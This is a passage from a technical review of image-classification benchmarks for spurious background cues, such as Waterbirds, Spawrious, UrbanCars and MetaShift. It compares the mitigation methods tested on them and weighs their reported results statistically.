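Training on the generated pictures roughly doubled accuracy on cues absent from training. The held-out set has only about 25 anchors, so each is worth four percentage points, but the improvement is much too large for the small sample to explain. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general ability to use the whole scene instead of relying on a dominant cue. The generated pictures also outnumbered the anchors by about ten to one, which may be why they worked better.

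The losses on ordinary questions, 16.6 points for Llama-3.2 and 14.0 for Qwen2.5-VL, suggest another explanation. The models may have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, because the answer that the picture most strongly suggests tends to be wrong in the training examples. That rule would work on new anchors but fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right.

Yang and colleagues instead interpret the loss as a sign that the models had relied on shortcuts to answer ordinary questions. The generated pictures without cues could help decide between the two explanations. A model that had learned to ignore cues should still do well on these pictures, but one that had learned to avoid the obvious answer should do worse than before.

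## Datasets that plant a cue in the training data

Nobody can list every cue in a web-sized training set, but researchers who build their own training set can choose a cue to plant in it. They also choose how often the cue appears with the label, for instance in 95% of the training images. They then train a network on those images and test it on others where that correlation no longer holds. They usually report worst-group accuracy.

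This design tests training methods, not finished classifiers that someone else trained on other pictures.

Planting the cue also helps separate the effect of the background from the difficulty of the animals, which CounterAnimal could not do. Its vultures in trees may be harder to recognise than its vultures in the sky for reasons other than the background. When the builder assigns the backgrounds, the animals themselves should be about equally difficult across them.

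### Waterbirds

The best-known dataset of this kind is Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues built to test group DRO. The birds come from CUB, a collection of bird photographs with a species label and a mask for each bird. Seabirds such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins count as waterbirds, as do waterfowl such as mallards and grebes. All other species count as landbirds.

Sagawa and colleagues cut out each bird and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of landscape and interior photographs. The water scenes show oceans or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water backgrounds and 95% of landbirds appear on land backgrounds.

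| Training images | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that uses only the background classifies 4,555 of these 4,795 images correctly (95%) and gets the other 240 wrong. Waterbirds on land are the hardest group to learn because there are only 56 of them, and because the land background and the high share of landbirds in the training set (77%) both bias a network towards predicting "landbird".

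In the validation and test sets, half of each class appears on each background, so the rare groups are large enough for their accuracy to be measured. When Sagawa and colleagues report average accuracy, they still weight each group by its share of the training set, so a classifier that used only the background would average about 95% on the test set too.

They trained a ResNet-50 that had already learned from ImageNet, using three sets of training settings.

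| Settings | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 300 passes through the data | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| A single pass | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

With ordinary training (ERM), worst-group accuracy ranged from 6.7% to 60.0%, while average accuracy changed by only 3.5 percentage points. After one pass through the training data, the network classified images mostly by their background. After 300 passes, it had fitted every training image, including the 56 exceptions, and some of what it learned from them also applied to the test images.

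Two papers from 2026 report ERM baselines of about 74% and 75% with the same architecture. A method that reaches 80% would improve on the first baseline by about 6 percentage points and on the second by about 5.

### How mitigation methods use the groups

Group DRO replaces ERM's average over all images with the average for the worst group:

θ̂ = argmin over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), summed over the images in group g

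Here n_g is the number of training images in group g. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the network does badly on that group. If waterbirds on land have the highest error, that group soon gets most of the weight, even if it has few images.

Accuracy also tends to drop more from training to test for small groups. For the group DRO network with the strong penalty, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried adding C/√n_g to each group's error, where C is a constant and n_g is the number of training images in the group. The added term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

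Reweighting is a simpler method that multiplies each image's error by a weight, usually in inverse proportion to the size of its group, so one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. These weights stay fixed throughout training, whereas group DRO adjusts them as errors change. Just Train Twice needs no group labels in training. It gives extra weight to the images that a first network misclassified, on the assumption that most of them come from the rare groups.

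Invariant risk minimisation, proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues, needs training data from several environments where the cue's reliability differs. It looks for features for which the same final layer is best in every environment. Suppose water matches the label 95% of the time in one environment and 70% in another. The evidence from water, in log-odds, is log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 in the first and log(0.70/0.30) ≈ 0.8 in the second, so no single weight on water is best in both. The bird's shape is equally informative in both, so the method keeps it. Waterbirds has only one training set, so researchers have to use the background labels to divide it into environments before applying the method.

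Deep feature reweighting (DFR) uses the group labels to build a set with equal numbers from each group, then retrains the final layer on it. This is quick, but the rest of the network stays frozen, so it can work only if the existing features describe the bird well enough.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, compares retraining only a network's final layer with retraining the whole network. Alavi's method, PEEL, trains networks on pictures in which an edit has randomised the cue. On a version of Waterbirds, starting from an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, retraining the final layer alone raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. For a network trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four planted cues, retraining the final layer reached only 19.0%, against 71.3% for the whole network, apparently because the original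 network had not learned enough about the animals for a new final layer to use. The good Waterbirds results of DFR, which also retrains only the final layer, therefore depend heavily on ImageNet pretraining.

### Two cues at once: UrbanCars and ImageNet-W

UrbanCars, which Li, Evtimov and others introduced in 2023, has two planted cues, while Waterbirds has one. (This Li did not write the background-pairing study.) The task is to tell urban cars from country cars, and the cues are the background and a second object, each of which usually matches the label. If two such cues each match 95% of the time, independently of each other, both fail to match the label in only one picture in 400.

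The 2023 paper found that training a network to ignore one cue can increase its errors when the other is misleading. The paper named this problem after Whac-A-Mole, the arcade game in which another mole pops up after each hit. In Alavi's experiments on UrbanCars, Just Train Twice closed the accuracy gap for misleading backgrounds but widened the gap for misleading objects to 16.4 points.

The obvious explanation is that the network comes to rely more on the remaining cue, but Alavi shows that this isn't necessary. In a simplified linear model, a picture's score for the correct class is

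evidence from the object + cues that match the label − cues that conflict with it

and the classifier is right if the total is positive. Suppose the car contributes 1, the background 2 and the second object 1.5. When only the second object is misleading, the score is 1 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.5, and the classifier is right. Once training removes the background's influence, the score is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and it is wrong. The weight on the second object hasn't changed. The network has lost a matching background that used to outvote the misleading object. When both cues mislead, the score rises from −2.5 to −0.5, so the worst case still improves.

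Alavi tested this prediction by adding a watermark to Waterbirds images. In the training set, the background matched the label in 95% of images and the watermark matched it in 90%. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on edited images that randomise one or both cues.

| Cues randomised | Only background misleading | Only watermark misleading | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
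| Background | – | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | – | 85.8% |
| Both | – | – | 98.2% |

Removing either cue made the other one more harmful, by 3.8 or 5.7 points, while the worst group improved greatly. In the cat and dog experiment, 97.6% of the statistically significant changes were in the predicted direction. Contrary to prediction, groups whose misleading cues had all been dealt with lost 8.5 points after further edits, mostly when the last cue was removed. The animals in those pictures were hard to recognise, and the remaining cues had helped identify them. Alavi's paper is a preprint by a single author who discloses extensive use of AI tools for the theory, code and text, so independent replication would be useful.

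ImageNet-W, from the same 2023 paper as UrbanCars, adds a watermark to ImageNet's test pictures and leaves the training data unchanged. Networks learn to respond to watermarks from ordinary ImageNet training, so ImageNet-W can test classifiers that are already trained. Each picture exists with and without the watermark. Natural photographs rarely come in such pairs, so *SwordBench* uses ImageNet-W to check methods that erase a cue from a network's features.

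### Generated dogs: Spawrious

In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) replaced pasting with a text-to-image generator, which produced complete pictures of four dog breeds (bulldog, dachshund, labrador and corgi) in six settings, such as desert, jungle and snow. They also varied how the settings correspond to breeds.

In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own setting in 90% of its training pictures, and all four share another setting in the remaining 10%. At test time the breeds change settings. For example, bulldogs might appear mostly in the desert and corgis mostly in the snow during training, and then bulldogs appear in the snow during testing. The shared setting gives a training method some pictures in which the background doesn't help tell the breeds apart.

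In the many-to-many version, two dog breeds share one pair of backgrounds and the other two share another pair, with no exceptions in the training images. The test images swap the pairs. During training, a network can use the background to rule out two of the four breeds, but it has to learn something about the dogs to tell the remaining two apart. If it still rules out breeds by background at test time, it excludes the correct one.

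Each version has easy, medium and hard splits. In 2023, none of the methods that Lynch and colleagues tested with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classified more than 70% of the pictures in the hardest split correctly.

Alavi compared methods on all three datasets with the same architecture and optimiser. The table gives worst-group accuracy, using the hard splits of Spawrious.

| Training | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | Spawrious, one-to-one | Spawrious, many-to-many |
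|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.1% | 20.0% | 55.1% | 34.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 80.6% | 71.2% | 53.7% | 26.6% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 80.5% | 80.1% | 40.2% |
| DFR | 92.2% | 86.9% | 71.9% | 44.1% |

These methods now have the least room for improvement on Waterbirds. On UrbanCars, the gap between ERM and the other methods is more than 50 points, and all four methods fail on the many-to-many dog images. The methods' ranking also changes between datasets, a problem that Bell and colleagues found across a wider set of benchmarks.

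### What the design takes for granted

Most of these methods need someone to identify the cue beforehand, as Yang and colleagues point out. Benchmark builders know the cue because they planted it, but a developer with ordinary photographs may not know what it is. Even a developer who guessed correctly would have to label the background of every training picture.

Group DRO can work with imperfect group labels. In an experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the "male" label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% with the right labels and 37.8% for ERM. But lipstick is closely related to gender, so the experiment doesn't show whether a weaker substitute would work.

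The Waterbirds validation set also provides information about the cue, because it is balanced across backgrounds. Developers use it to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and even its plain average accuracy favours networks that ignore the background. Sagawa and colleagues chose this set-up to make comparisons more stable, and warn that tuning would be harder and noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training data. With the same 95% split, a validation set of 1,000 pictures might contain a dozen waterbirds on land.

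A particular weakness of Waterbirds is that its birds are pasted onto backgrounds. Hosseini and colleagues object that a modern model may misclassify these pictures because they look artificial. All four groups contain pasted birds, so artefacts alone can't easily explain why a model does much worse on one group than another, but they can lower accuracy on every group. Generated pictures avoid cut-out edges but have their own oddities. Real photographs sorted by context, as in MetaShift, avoid both problems.

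Labels are another source of error, as in CelebA, which papers usually report alongside Waterbirds even though its cue occurs naturally. When Hosseini and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL whether people in CelebA had blond hair, it was right for 96.6% of blond men, the group on which ERM does badly. Its lowest score was 74.8%, for women labelled as not blond. Part of that shortfall is due to the labels, because the hair colour in many of the disputed pictures was ambiguous even to people.

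### Swapping backgrounds automatically

In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) try to manage without group labels. Their method, AutoBackSwap, trains a small network to find the object, cuts the object out, fills the hole in the background, and pastes objects onto randomly chosen backgrounds to make new training pictures. To train the network for Waterbirds, one person spent just over four hours marking the bird's position on a coarse grid in 287 pictures.

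They also made the task harder by removing the 240 training images in which the bird and background do not match. They built another dataset, Spurious Vehicles, with sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in urban, highway, rural and off-road scenes, arranged like the many-to-many dogs. The table gives worst-group accuracy. "Exact masks" is a 2021 method by Chang and others that also erases and refills parts of the picture but requires a full mask of every object. The models in the last two rows were not trained on these datasets.

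| Method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds, no exceptions | Spawrious, one-to-one hard | Spawrious, many-to-many hard | Spurious Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 33.4% | 71.7% | 51.3% | 9.5% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% | 80.1% | 47.1% | 4.8% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% | 64.5% | 39.1% | 9.2% |
| Exact masks | 85.7% | 79.1% | 74.9% | 66.7% | 87.5% |
| AutoBackSwap | about 93% | 92.2% | 81.4% | 64.3% | 87.2% |
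| CLIP | 31.5% | 31.5% | 79.6% | 79.9% | – |
| Qwen3-VL | 70.6% | 70.6% | 73.4% | 73.8% | – |

When the training data had no exceptions to the planted cue, group DRO and DFR did worse than ERM, because both work by giving more influence to rare groups and there were none left. They failed on the many-to-many dogs and the vehicles for the same reason. AutoBackSwap creates its own exceptions, so its performance barely dropped.

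AutoBackSwap also has an advantage on Waterbirds that it wouldn't have on real photographs. It cuts out birds and pastes them onto other scenes, as Sagawa and colleagues did to make the test pictures. On the generated datasets, where the test pictures aren't pasted, its lead over the exact-mask method mostly disappears. On four of the six Spawrious splits, it had the best worst-group accuracy of the trained methods, but two of those leads, over different methods, were 1.3 points or less.

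Alavi's results show how much the builder's own editing tools help. PEEL scored 94.0% on Waterbirds with exact background swaps, while a version that had to discover the cue and make its edits with an image generator scored 80.0%. The generator seldom damaged the object, but only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed the automatic check changed the kind of background.

The two papers also report different baseline results. On the hard splits of Spawrious, Roder and Schweighofer's ERM networks scored about 17 points higher than Alavi's, and DFR did worse than ERM in their experiments but better in Alavi's. Part of the difference on the many-to-many split may come from how the splits are named, because the difficulty levels in the Spawrious paper don't match those in its code, and Roder and Schweighofer followed the code.

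### Does Waterbirds still tell good methods from bad?

Vision-language models don't train on the Waterbirds pictures, so the dataset serves as a test of the finished model. Roder and Schweighofer asked Qwen3-VL whether each picture showed a landbird or a waterbird and told it to ignore the background. It averaged 86.5%, with 70.6% on the worst group, below the ERM-trained ResNet-50. They report that it did much worse without the instruction, but give no figures.

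The prompt didn't define "waterbird", so some errors may come from the category being unclear. Hosseini and colleagues included a list of the birds that count as waterbirds in their question and reported results for all four groups.

| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 94.6% | 81.4% | 64.0% | 96.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 59.3% | 13.2% | 77.4% | 99.8% |
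| Llama-3.2 | 94.3% | 79.9% | 39.0% | 70.9% |

All three models did worse on waterbirds when the background was land and worse on landbirds when it was water. This pattern is good evidence that the background influenced the answers, because if forests only made birds harder to see, the models would have done worse on landbirds there too. It also contradicts the same paper's statement that Waterbirds does not challenge such models.

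On Spawrious, by contrast, CLIP did better than Qwen3-VL on all six splits without being told to ignore anything, and on three of them its worst-group accuracy was higher than that of every trained method. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that dog pictures are common in CLIP's training data and that breeds are not strongly linked to particular scenery in it. The planted link between breed and setting exists only in Spawrious's training pictures, which CLIP never used. Web pictures of waterbirds also usually show them near water, so a pre-trained model may already have learned that cue.

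Evidence that some pre-trained features escape the planted cue comes from Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*. They wanted to use Waterbirds to measure how well a tool removes a spurious cue from the features of DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer. Their score was

(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy with balanced training − accuracy before)

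where "before" means a simple classifier that learned from the skewed training set. They dropped the test because the three models did not seem to pick up the correlation in the first place. If skewed and balanced training give nearly the same accuracy, the denominator is close to zero and the score is mostly noise.

This evidence is thin because it is a remark in an appendix, with no figures or explanation, and the score uses overall accuracy, which could hide low accuracy on one group. Alavi's results for CLIP suggest the opposite. On Waterbirds with the added watermark, removing one cue changed CLIP's group accuracies in the predicted directions, both when the whole network was fine-tuned and when only a simple classifier was added. CLIP's features therefore did not keep the classifier from using the cues.

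Waterbirds can still distinguish between training methods that start from an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, where ERM scores about 75% and the best methods score over 90%. It is much less informative when the starting networks differ, because a high score may come from the pre-training rather than the mitigation method. A fair comparison needs an ERM result from the same starting network. If that result is already close to the score with balanced training, a mitigation method can improve it only slightly.

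Removing the training images in which bird and background do not match restores much of the difficulty, at least for the ResNet-50, whose worst-group accuracy under ERM fell from 74.9% to 33.4%. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) makes the same change with a CLIP network, raising the share of matching images from 95% to 100%, and reports that its own method is almost equally accurate at both rates.

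## MetaShift: one photo collection divided into thousands of contexts

Waterbirds and Spawrious use pasted or generated pictures to control how often an object appears with a background. *MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) offers similar control with ordinary photographs. It divides an existing collection, Visual Genome, into 12,868 sets, each showing one class in one context, such as cats with sinks or dogs with surfboards. Researchers can train a network on some sets and test it on others, so Liang and Zou call it a dataset of datasets. It covers 410 classes, with an average of 31 sets per class and 200 photographs per set.

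### From tags to sets

Visual Genome suits this purpose because its photographs come with lists of the objects in them. Liang and Zou used a cleaned version with 113,018 photographs and 1,702 kinds of object. To build the sets for cats, they took every photograph tagged "cat" and made a candidate set for each of the other tags, such as sink or faucet. They then dropped sets below a minimum size, for example 25 photographs.

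Most contexts are objects, but 37 are general settings, such as indoors or rainy, and 114 are attributes, such as black or jumping. An attribute usually describes the object, so a set such as black dogs is defined by the dog's color rather than its surroundings.

A photograph with many tags belongs to many sets. At 200 photographs each, the 12,868 sets have about 2.6 million entries, so each photograph appears in about 23 sets on average. To keep track of this, Liang and Zou drew a graph for each class, in which every set is a node and the weight of a link is the overlap coefficient:

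overlap(X, Y) = photographs in both sets / photographs in the smaller set

Suppose photographs 1 to 8 show cats with sinks and photographs 5 to 9 show cats with faucets. The sets share four photographs and the smaller one has five, so the overlap is 4/5 = 0.8. Intersection over union would be 4/9, or 0.44. The difference is greater when a small set lies inside a large one. If all five photographs of cats with remote controls are also among the 500 photographs of cats with sofas, the overlap is 1, while intersection over union is 0.01. Liang and Zou removed weak links, such as those with an overlap below 0.1.

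### Turning overlap into distance

The overlap between two sets is zero whenever they share no photographs, even if both are full of bathrooms. Liang and Zou therefore used spectral embedding, which gives each set a position in space so that strongly linked sets are close together. It makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ Aᵢⱼ × ‖Xᵢ − Xⱼ‖², summed over all pairs of sets

Here Aᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between sets i and j, and Xᵢ is the position of set i. Putting every set at the same point would make the sum zero, so the method also fixes the centre and the spread along each axis. The distance d between two contexts is the straight-line distance between their positions.

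Suppose the set of cat photographs with sinks overlaps equally with the set with toothbrushes and the set with plates, but no photograph has both a toothbrush and a plate. On a single axis, the toothbrush set is at −0.71, the sink set at 0 and the plate set at 0.71. The toothbrush and plate sets are the farthest apart, at d = 1.41.

### Moving the training context away from the test

The first experiment keeps the test pictures fixed and changes the training pictures. In the cat and dog task, the test set is 129 pictures of dogs with shelves, and the training cats are always with sofas and beds. The training dogs come from one of four pairs of contexts, listed here by increasing distance from shelves: cabinets and beds, bags and boxes, benches and bikes, and boats and surfboards. Each training set has 400 pictures, and the model is a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Liang and Zou built three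 other tasks in the same way.

The table shows the accuracy of ordinary training (ERM), with the distance in brackets.

| Task and test pictures | Nearest | Second | Third | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog: 129 dogs with shelves | 84.4% (0.44) | 60.5% (0.71) | 35.7% (1.12) | 24.0% (1.43) |
| Bus or truck: 161 trucks with airplanes | 95.0% (0.81) | 86.3% (1.20) | 70.2% (1.42) | 60.9% (1.52) |
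| Elephant or horse: 140 horses with barns | 96.4% (0.44) | 82.1% (0.63) | 79.3% (0.89) | 72.9% (1.44) |
| Bowl or cup: 375 cups with coffee | 88.8% (0.16) | 76.8% (0.47) | 40.1% (1.03) | 27.6% (1.31) |

Accuracy fell at every step in all four tasks, so d puts the training contexts within a task in a sensible order, but it doesn't work as a common scale across tasks. At a distance of about 1.43, the networks recognised 24.0% of the dogs, 70.2% of the trucks and 72.9% of the horses. Each class has its own graph, so there is little reason to expect equal distances to mean the same thing. The formula in the paper also can't produce a distance above √2 (about 1.41), so the reported values of up to 1.52 must come from a different scaling.

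Liang and Zou compared ERM with four mitigation methods. Two of them, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and group DRO, also feature in the Waterbirds literature. The other two, CORAL and CDANN, push the network towards features that look alike across training contexts. These are the results for dogs with shelves:

| Method | d = 0.44 | d = 1.12 | d = 1.43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.4% | 35.7% | 24.0% |
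| IRM | 81.4% | 38.0% | 34.1% |
| Group DRO | 83.7% | 43.4% | 26.4% |
| CORAL | 79.8% | 48.1% | 30.2% |
| CDANN | 72.9% | 38.0% | 32.6% |

The MetaShift paper concludes that ERM does best when the shift is moderate and that the other methods usually beat it when the shift is large, though no single method is consistently best.

### What 129 dogs can settle

At the largest distance, the standard error of ERM's score is 3.8 percentage points. The 60-point fall from the nearest context to the farthest is therefore far too large to be due to chance, but the differences between methods might not be.

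ERM came first at the smallest distance in all four tasks, but it never beat the next method by more than three pictures, and for dogs it won by only one. This consistency is some evidence that ERM is at least as good as the others on small shifts. A version with ten animal classes gives better evidence, because ERM led there by 6.3 points.

At the largest distance, IRM recognised 44 of the 129 dogs and ERM 31. This lead of 13 would be hard to attribute to chance if the two networks gave different answers on about 20 dogs, but chance could reasonably explain it if they differed on about 60. The paper doesn't report how often they differed. The scores also match whole numbers of dogs out of 129, which suggests that each comes from a single training run, and another run might have given a different order.

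Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), including Liang and Zou, repeated the experiment in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*. They used a ResNet-50, three training runs, and a larger test set with 306 dogs and 235 cats on shelves. The effect of distance held up, with ERM's worst-group accuracy falling from 80.1% at the smallest distance to 33.2% at the largest. IRM lost its lead, scoring 32.0% at the largest distance. CORAL had beaten ERM by 12.4 points at d = 1.12 in the original experiment but trailed it by 4.5 points in the repeat.

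Yao and colleagues' own method, LISA, trains on blends of pictures that share a class but come from different contexts. It scored best at every distance, leading the next method by 3.3 points at the largest distance and by less at the others.

One of the original differences is too large to be explained by sampling error. On cups at the largest distance, IRM scored 40.4% and ERM 27.6%, a gap of more than three standard errors. Variation between training runs could still explain this gap.

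### Relying on the scene or favouring "cat"

Random guessing would score 50%, so a network that recognises 24.0% of dogs is systematically calling them cats. In its training photos, cats appeared with sofas and beds, and dogs with boats and surfboards, so it may have learned that indoor scenes mean "cat". But a bias towards "cat" in every scene would produce the same errors. The test set has no cats, so the score is only the share of dogs recognised (recall), and a network that always answered "dog" would get 100%.

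The experiment has an important advantage over CounterAnimal. Its test pictures stay the same, so the drop can't come from harder pictures. However, changing the contexts of the training dogs changes more than their distance from shelves. Dogs on surfboards may be small or wet, and a network may learn less from them about what dogs look like.

The scene also becomes a better predictor of the class. In the nearest condition, some cats and some dogs appeared with beds, so the network saw examples where the context did not identify the animal. In the other conditions, the two classes share no named context. The truck task partly tests this explanation. In its farthest condition, buses and trucks both appeared with traffic lights, yet accuracy was the lowest of the four conditions.

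Another experiment by Liang and Zou gives more direct evidence that the scene matters. They trained a network on 26 sets of cats and dogs and recorded how each training step changed its error on other pictures from those sets and on 22 further sets. They used a regression to estimate which training sets helped or harmed which test sets. Indoor cats and indoor dogs conflicted severely, meaning that training on one raised the error on the other. A general preference for "cat" would not explain why the conflict was concentrated indoors. The evidence is still indirect because it describes a network during training, not the networks that scored 24.0% to 34.1%.

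Testing on both animals can help separate the two explanations. *Discover and Cure* (2023) uses a version with 201 cats and 259 dogs on shelves, plus 34 cats and 47 dogs for validation. The totals match the test pictures of Yao and colleagues. The training pictures show cats with sofas and beds, and dogs with benches and bikes. *HSFM* (2026) uses the same split. Since every test picture has a shelf, a network that relied only on that context would give the same answer for all of them, so it would classify every picture of one animal correctly and every picture of the other incorrectly.

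More recent networks do not show this pattern. In *A²*, Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) trained simple classifiers on DINOv2 features. With the smallest DINOv2 model, the classifier got 59.8% of the cat and dog test pictures right, and 56.0% of those in the worse group. If the test set was the version above, accuracy on the other animal was only about 63 to 65%, so a bias towards one answer explains few of the errors. The rest of the scenery could still have misled the classifier, because shelves appear in living rooms, shops and garages.

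A model can classify most of the pictures correctly without training on the task. OpenCLIP, a publicly available version of CLIP, got 92.4% right overall and 88.8% right in its worse group.

### Reducing the number of exceptions

Liang and Zou's second main experiment resembles Waterbirds more closely. Most cats in the training set are indoors and most dogs are outdoors, so outdoor cats and indoor dogs are the minority groups. The training set has 1,700 pictures, and the experiment reduces the minority share from 12% to 6% and then to 1%, or about 17 pictures. The test set has 576 pictures, balanced across the four groups.

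ERM's average accuracy fell from 84.0% to 75.9%, and its worst-group accuracy fell from 71.5% to 56.2%. With about 144 pictures per group, the standard error of a worst-group score is about 4 points, so the 15.3-point drop is probably real. Its exact size is uncertain, partly because the lowest of four noisy scores tends to underestimate the true worst-group accuracy.

Liang and Zou repeated the test with ten animal classes, and again with photographs from COCO. The table gives worst-group accuracy at two minority shares.

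| Method | Cats and dogs, 12% | Cats and dogs, 1% | Ten animals, 1% | COCO, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.5% | 56.2% | 33.9% | 45.2% |
| IRM | 72.9% | 52.8% | 44.3% | 45.8% |
| Group DRO | 70.1% | 57.6% | 52.0% | 50.0% |
| CORAL | 66.7% | 59.7% | 38.6% | 56.5% |
| CDANN | 75.0% | 62.5% | 56.7% | 52.7% |

On cats and dogs alone, CDANN's lead at 1% amounts to about nine pictures, which could be chance. But group DRO, CORAL and CDANN beat ERM at 1% in all three versions, and CDANN's 22.8-point lead on ten animals is too large to be sampling error. At 12%, two methods did better than ERM on cats and dogs and two did worse. So there is fairly good evidence that mitigation helps when exceptions are very rare, but only weak evidence that it helps otherwise.

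The three versions are not fully independent. The ten-animal test uses only its cat and dog pictures for scoring, and Visual Genome's photographs come from COCO. The code that Liang and Zou used for the ERM baseline automatically gives extra weight to rare contexts, which helps the baseline.

### What the tags leave out

The calculation of d does not use the photographs themselves. A bedroom with a small shelf in the corner and a close-up of a full bookcase both count as "shelf", although a network may represent them very differently. Two contexts can also be close because people often photograph them together, even if they look nothing alike. The distance is best read as a measure of how related two contexts are in ordinary photographs.

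Tags are also incomplete. An annotator who lists a dog and a sofa may leave out the shelf behind them, so the photograph stays out of the shelf set and may end up in training. Liang and Zou argue that such noise makes the tasks more realistic, since a real collection of indoor dogs might well include some outdoor ones. That is a fair point about training data, but noise in the test data makes the effect look smaller than it is. Suppose a network scores 90% indoors and 40% outdoors, and a fifth of the pictures in each test group belong in the other. The measured scores would be 80% and 50%, a gap of 30 points instead of 50.

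Noise matters even more when exceptions are rare. If 2% of the supposedly indoor cats and outdoor dogs have the wrong setting, a training set with a nominal 1% of exceptions really has about 3%.

Liang and Zou remove any training picture that also appears in the test set, which prevents direct leakage. Different test sets can still share pictures, which limits what a researcher can conclude from testing on many of them. For example, a network that fails on both dogs with sofas and dogs with cushions may have failed on the same pictures twice.

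The tags also don't record the dog's size or pose, and nothing separates the dog from its surroundings, so tests on different contexts have the same problem as CounterAnimal. A photograph with both a cat and a dog would qualify for both classes under the construction rule.

### Searching for contexts: NICO and NICO++

In *Towards Non-I.I.D. Image Classification*, He, Shen and Cui (2019) introduced an earlier dataset, NICO, which has nearly 25,000 pictures of ten kinds of animal and nine kinds of vehicle. They chose the contexts first, from tags that often occur with each class on a photo-sharing site, then searched Google and Bing for combinations such as a dog on a beach. People checked that each picture matched both the class and the context. Every class has nine or ten contexts, for a total of 188.

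NICO offers four ways to divide the pictures:

- Minimum bias ignores the contexts and splits the pictures at random.
- Proportional bias uses every context in training and testing but changes the shares, for instance by making one context five times as common as each of the others in training.
- Compositional bias leaves some of the test contexts out of training.
- Adversarial bias also chooses the pictures of other classes so that a context linked to one class in training appears with different classes in testing.

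Only adversarial bias is designed to make the context misleading. Compositional bias mainly tests whether a network can classify objects correctly in unfamiliar surroundings, and a network can fail that test without relying on a spurious cue.

He and colleagues measure shift from the pictures instead of the tags. They run the training and test pictures of a class through a network, average each of its features over the two groups, and calculate

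index = ‖(training average − test average) / standard deviation‖

where the division is feature by feature. In pictures drawn from ImageNet, this index correlated strongly with the error rate for each class (r = 0.95). It comes closer than d to measuring how different the pictures look, although it also picks up changes in the animals themselves, and its value depends on the network.

The averages of two random samples differ by chance, so a positive index doesn't prove a real shift, though He and colleagues treat it as proof. With 1,000 independent features, 800 training pictures and 200 test pictures, chance alone would give an index of about 2.5. NICO's animal classes have about that many pictures each, so part of the 3.85 measured on their random split may be noise.

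Many of NICO's contexts are something other than places, such as colours (white bears) or actions (climbing monkeys). *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) reports that few of the animal contexts represent distinct environments, and divides the pictures by colour instead. NICO's contexts also differ from class to class, so the dataset can't always supply the same scene for every animal.

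In *NICO++*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) addressed this by giving all 80 classes ten shared contexts, such as grass and water, and another ten specific to each class. They used more than 32,000 search phrases to download over a million pictures and kept the 232,400 that two annotators accepted. Most combinations of a class and a shared context have at least 200 pictures.

Because its classes share contexts, NICO++ lets researchers create a spurious correlation with real photographs, for example by training on dogs on grass and cats in water and then testing with the contexts swapped. MetaShift allows this only where both classes have enough pictures with the same tag. However, NICO++ relies on search engines, which may favour typical pictures of a dog on grass over accidental ones. It also cannot hold the dog itself constant while the scene changes.

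### How researchers use these datasets now

Papers use the name MetaShift for several different tests. In some, the training pictures show cats with sofas and beds, and the test pictures have shelves. *Change is Hard* (2023), a comparison of mitigation methods on 12 datasets, includes a cats and dogs version of MetaShift and adapts NICO++ for the same purpose. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) lists a version with two classes, two contexts, 2,276 training pictures and 874 test pictures. Scores on this version can't be compared with scores on dogs with shelves, because that test uses none of the training contexts.

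The adapted NICO++ has 60 classes and six contexts, which make 360 groups. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) notes that only 337 occur in training. The test set has 17,483 pictures, or about 49 per group, so worst-group accuracy depends heavily on chance. A network with a true accuracy of 85% on every group would still score around 70% on the lowest of the 360. One method in that paper averaged 85.0% and scored 35.3% on its worst group. Chance alone doesn't explain a score that low, but the 50-point difference overstates how much the method's true accuracy varies across groups.

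Most work uses a small part of MetaShift. The scripts described in MetaShift's *Getting Started* page build only eight of the 410 classes by default, and Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for MetaShift*, which describes a downloadable version, lists the same eight.

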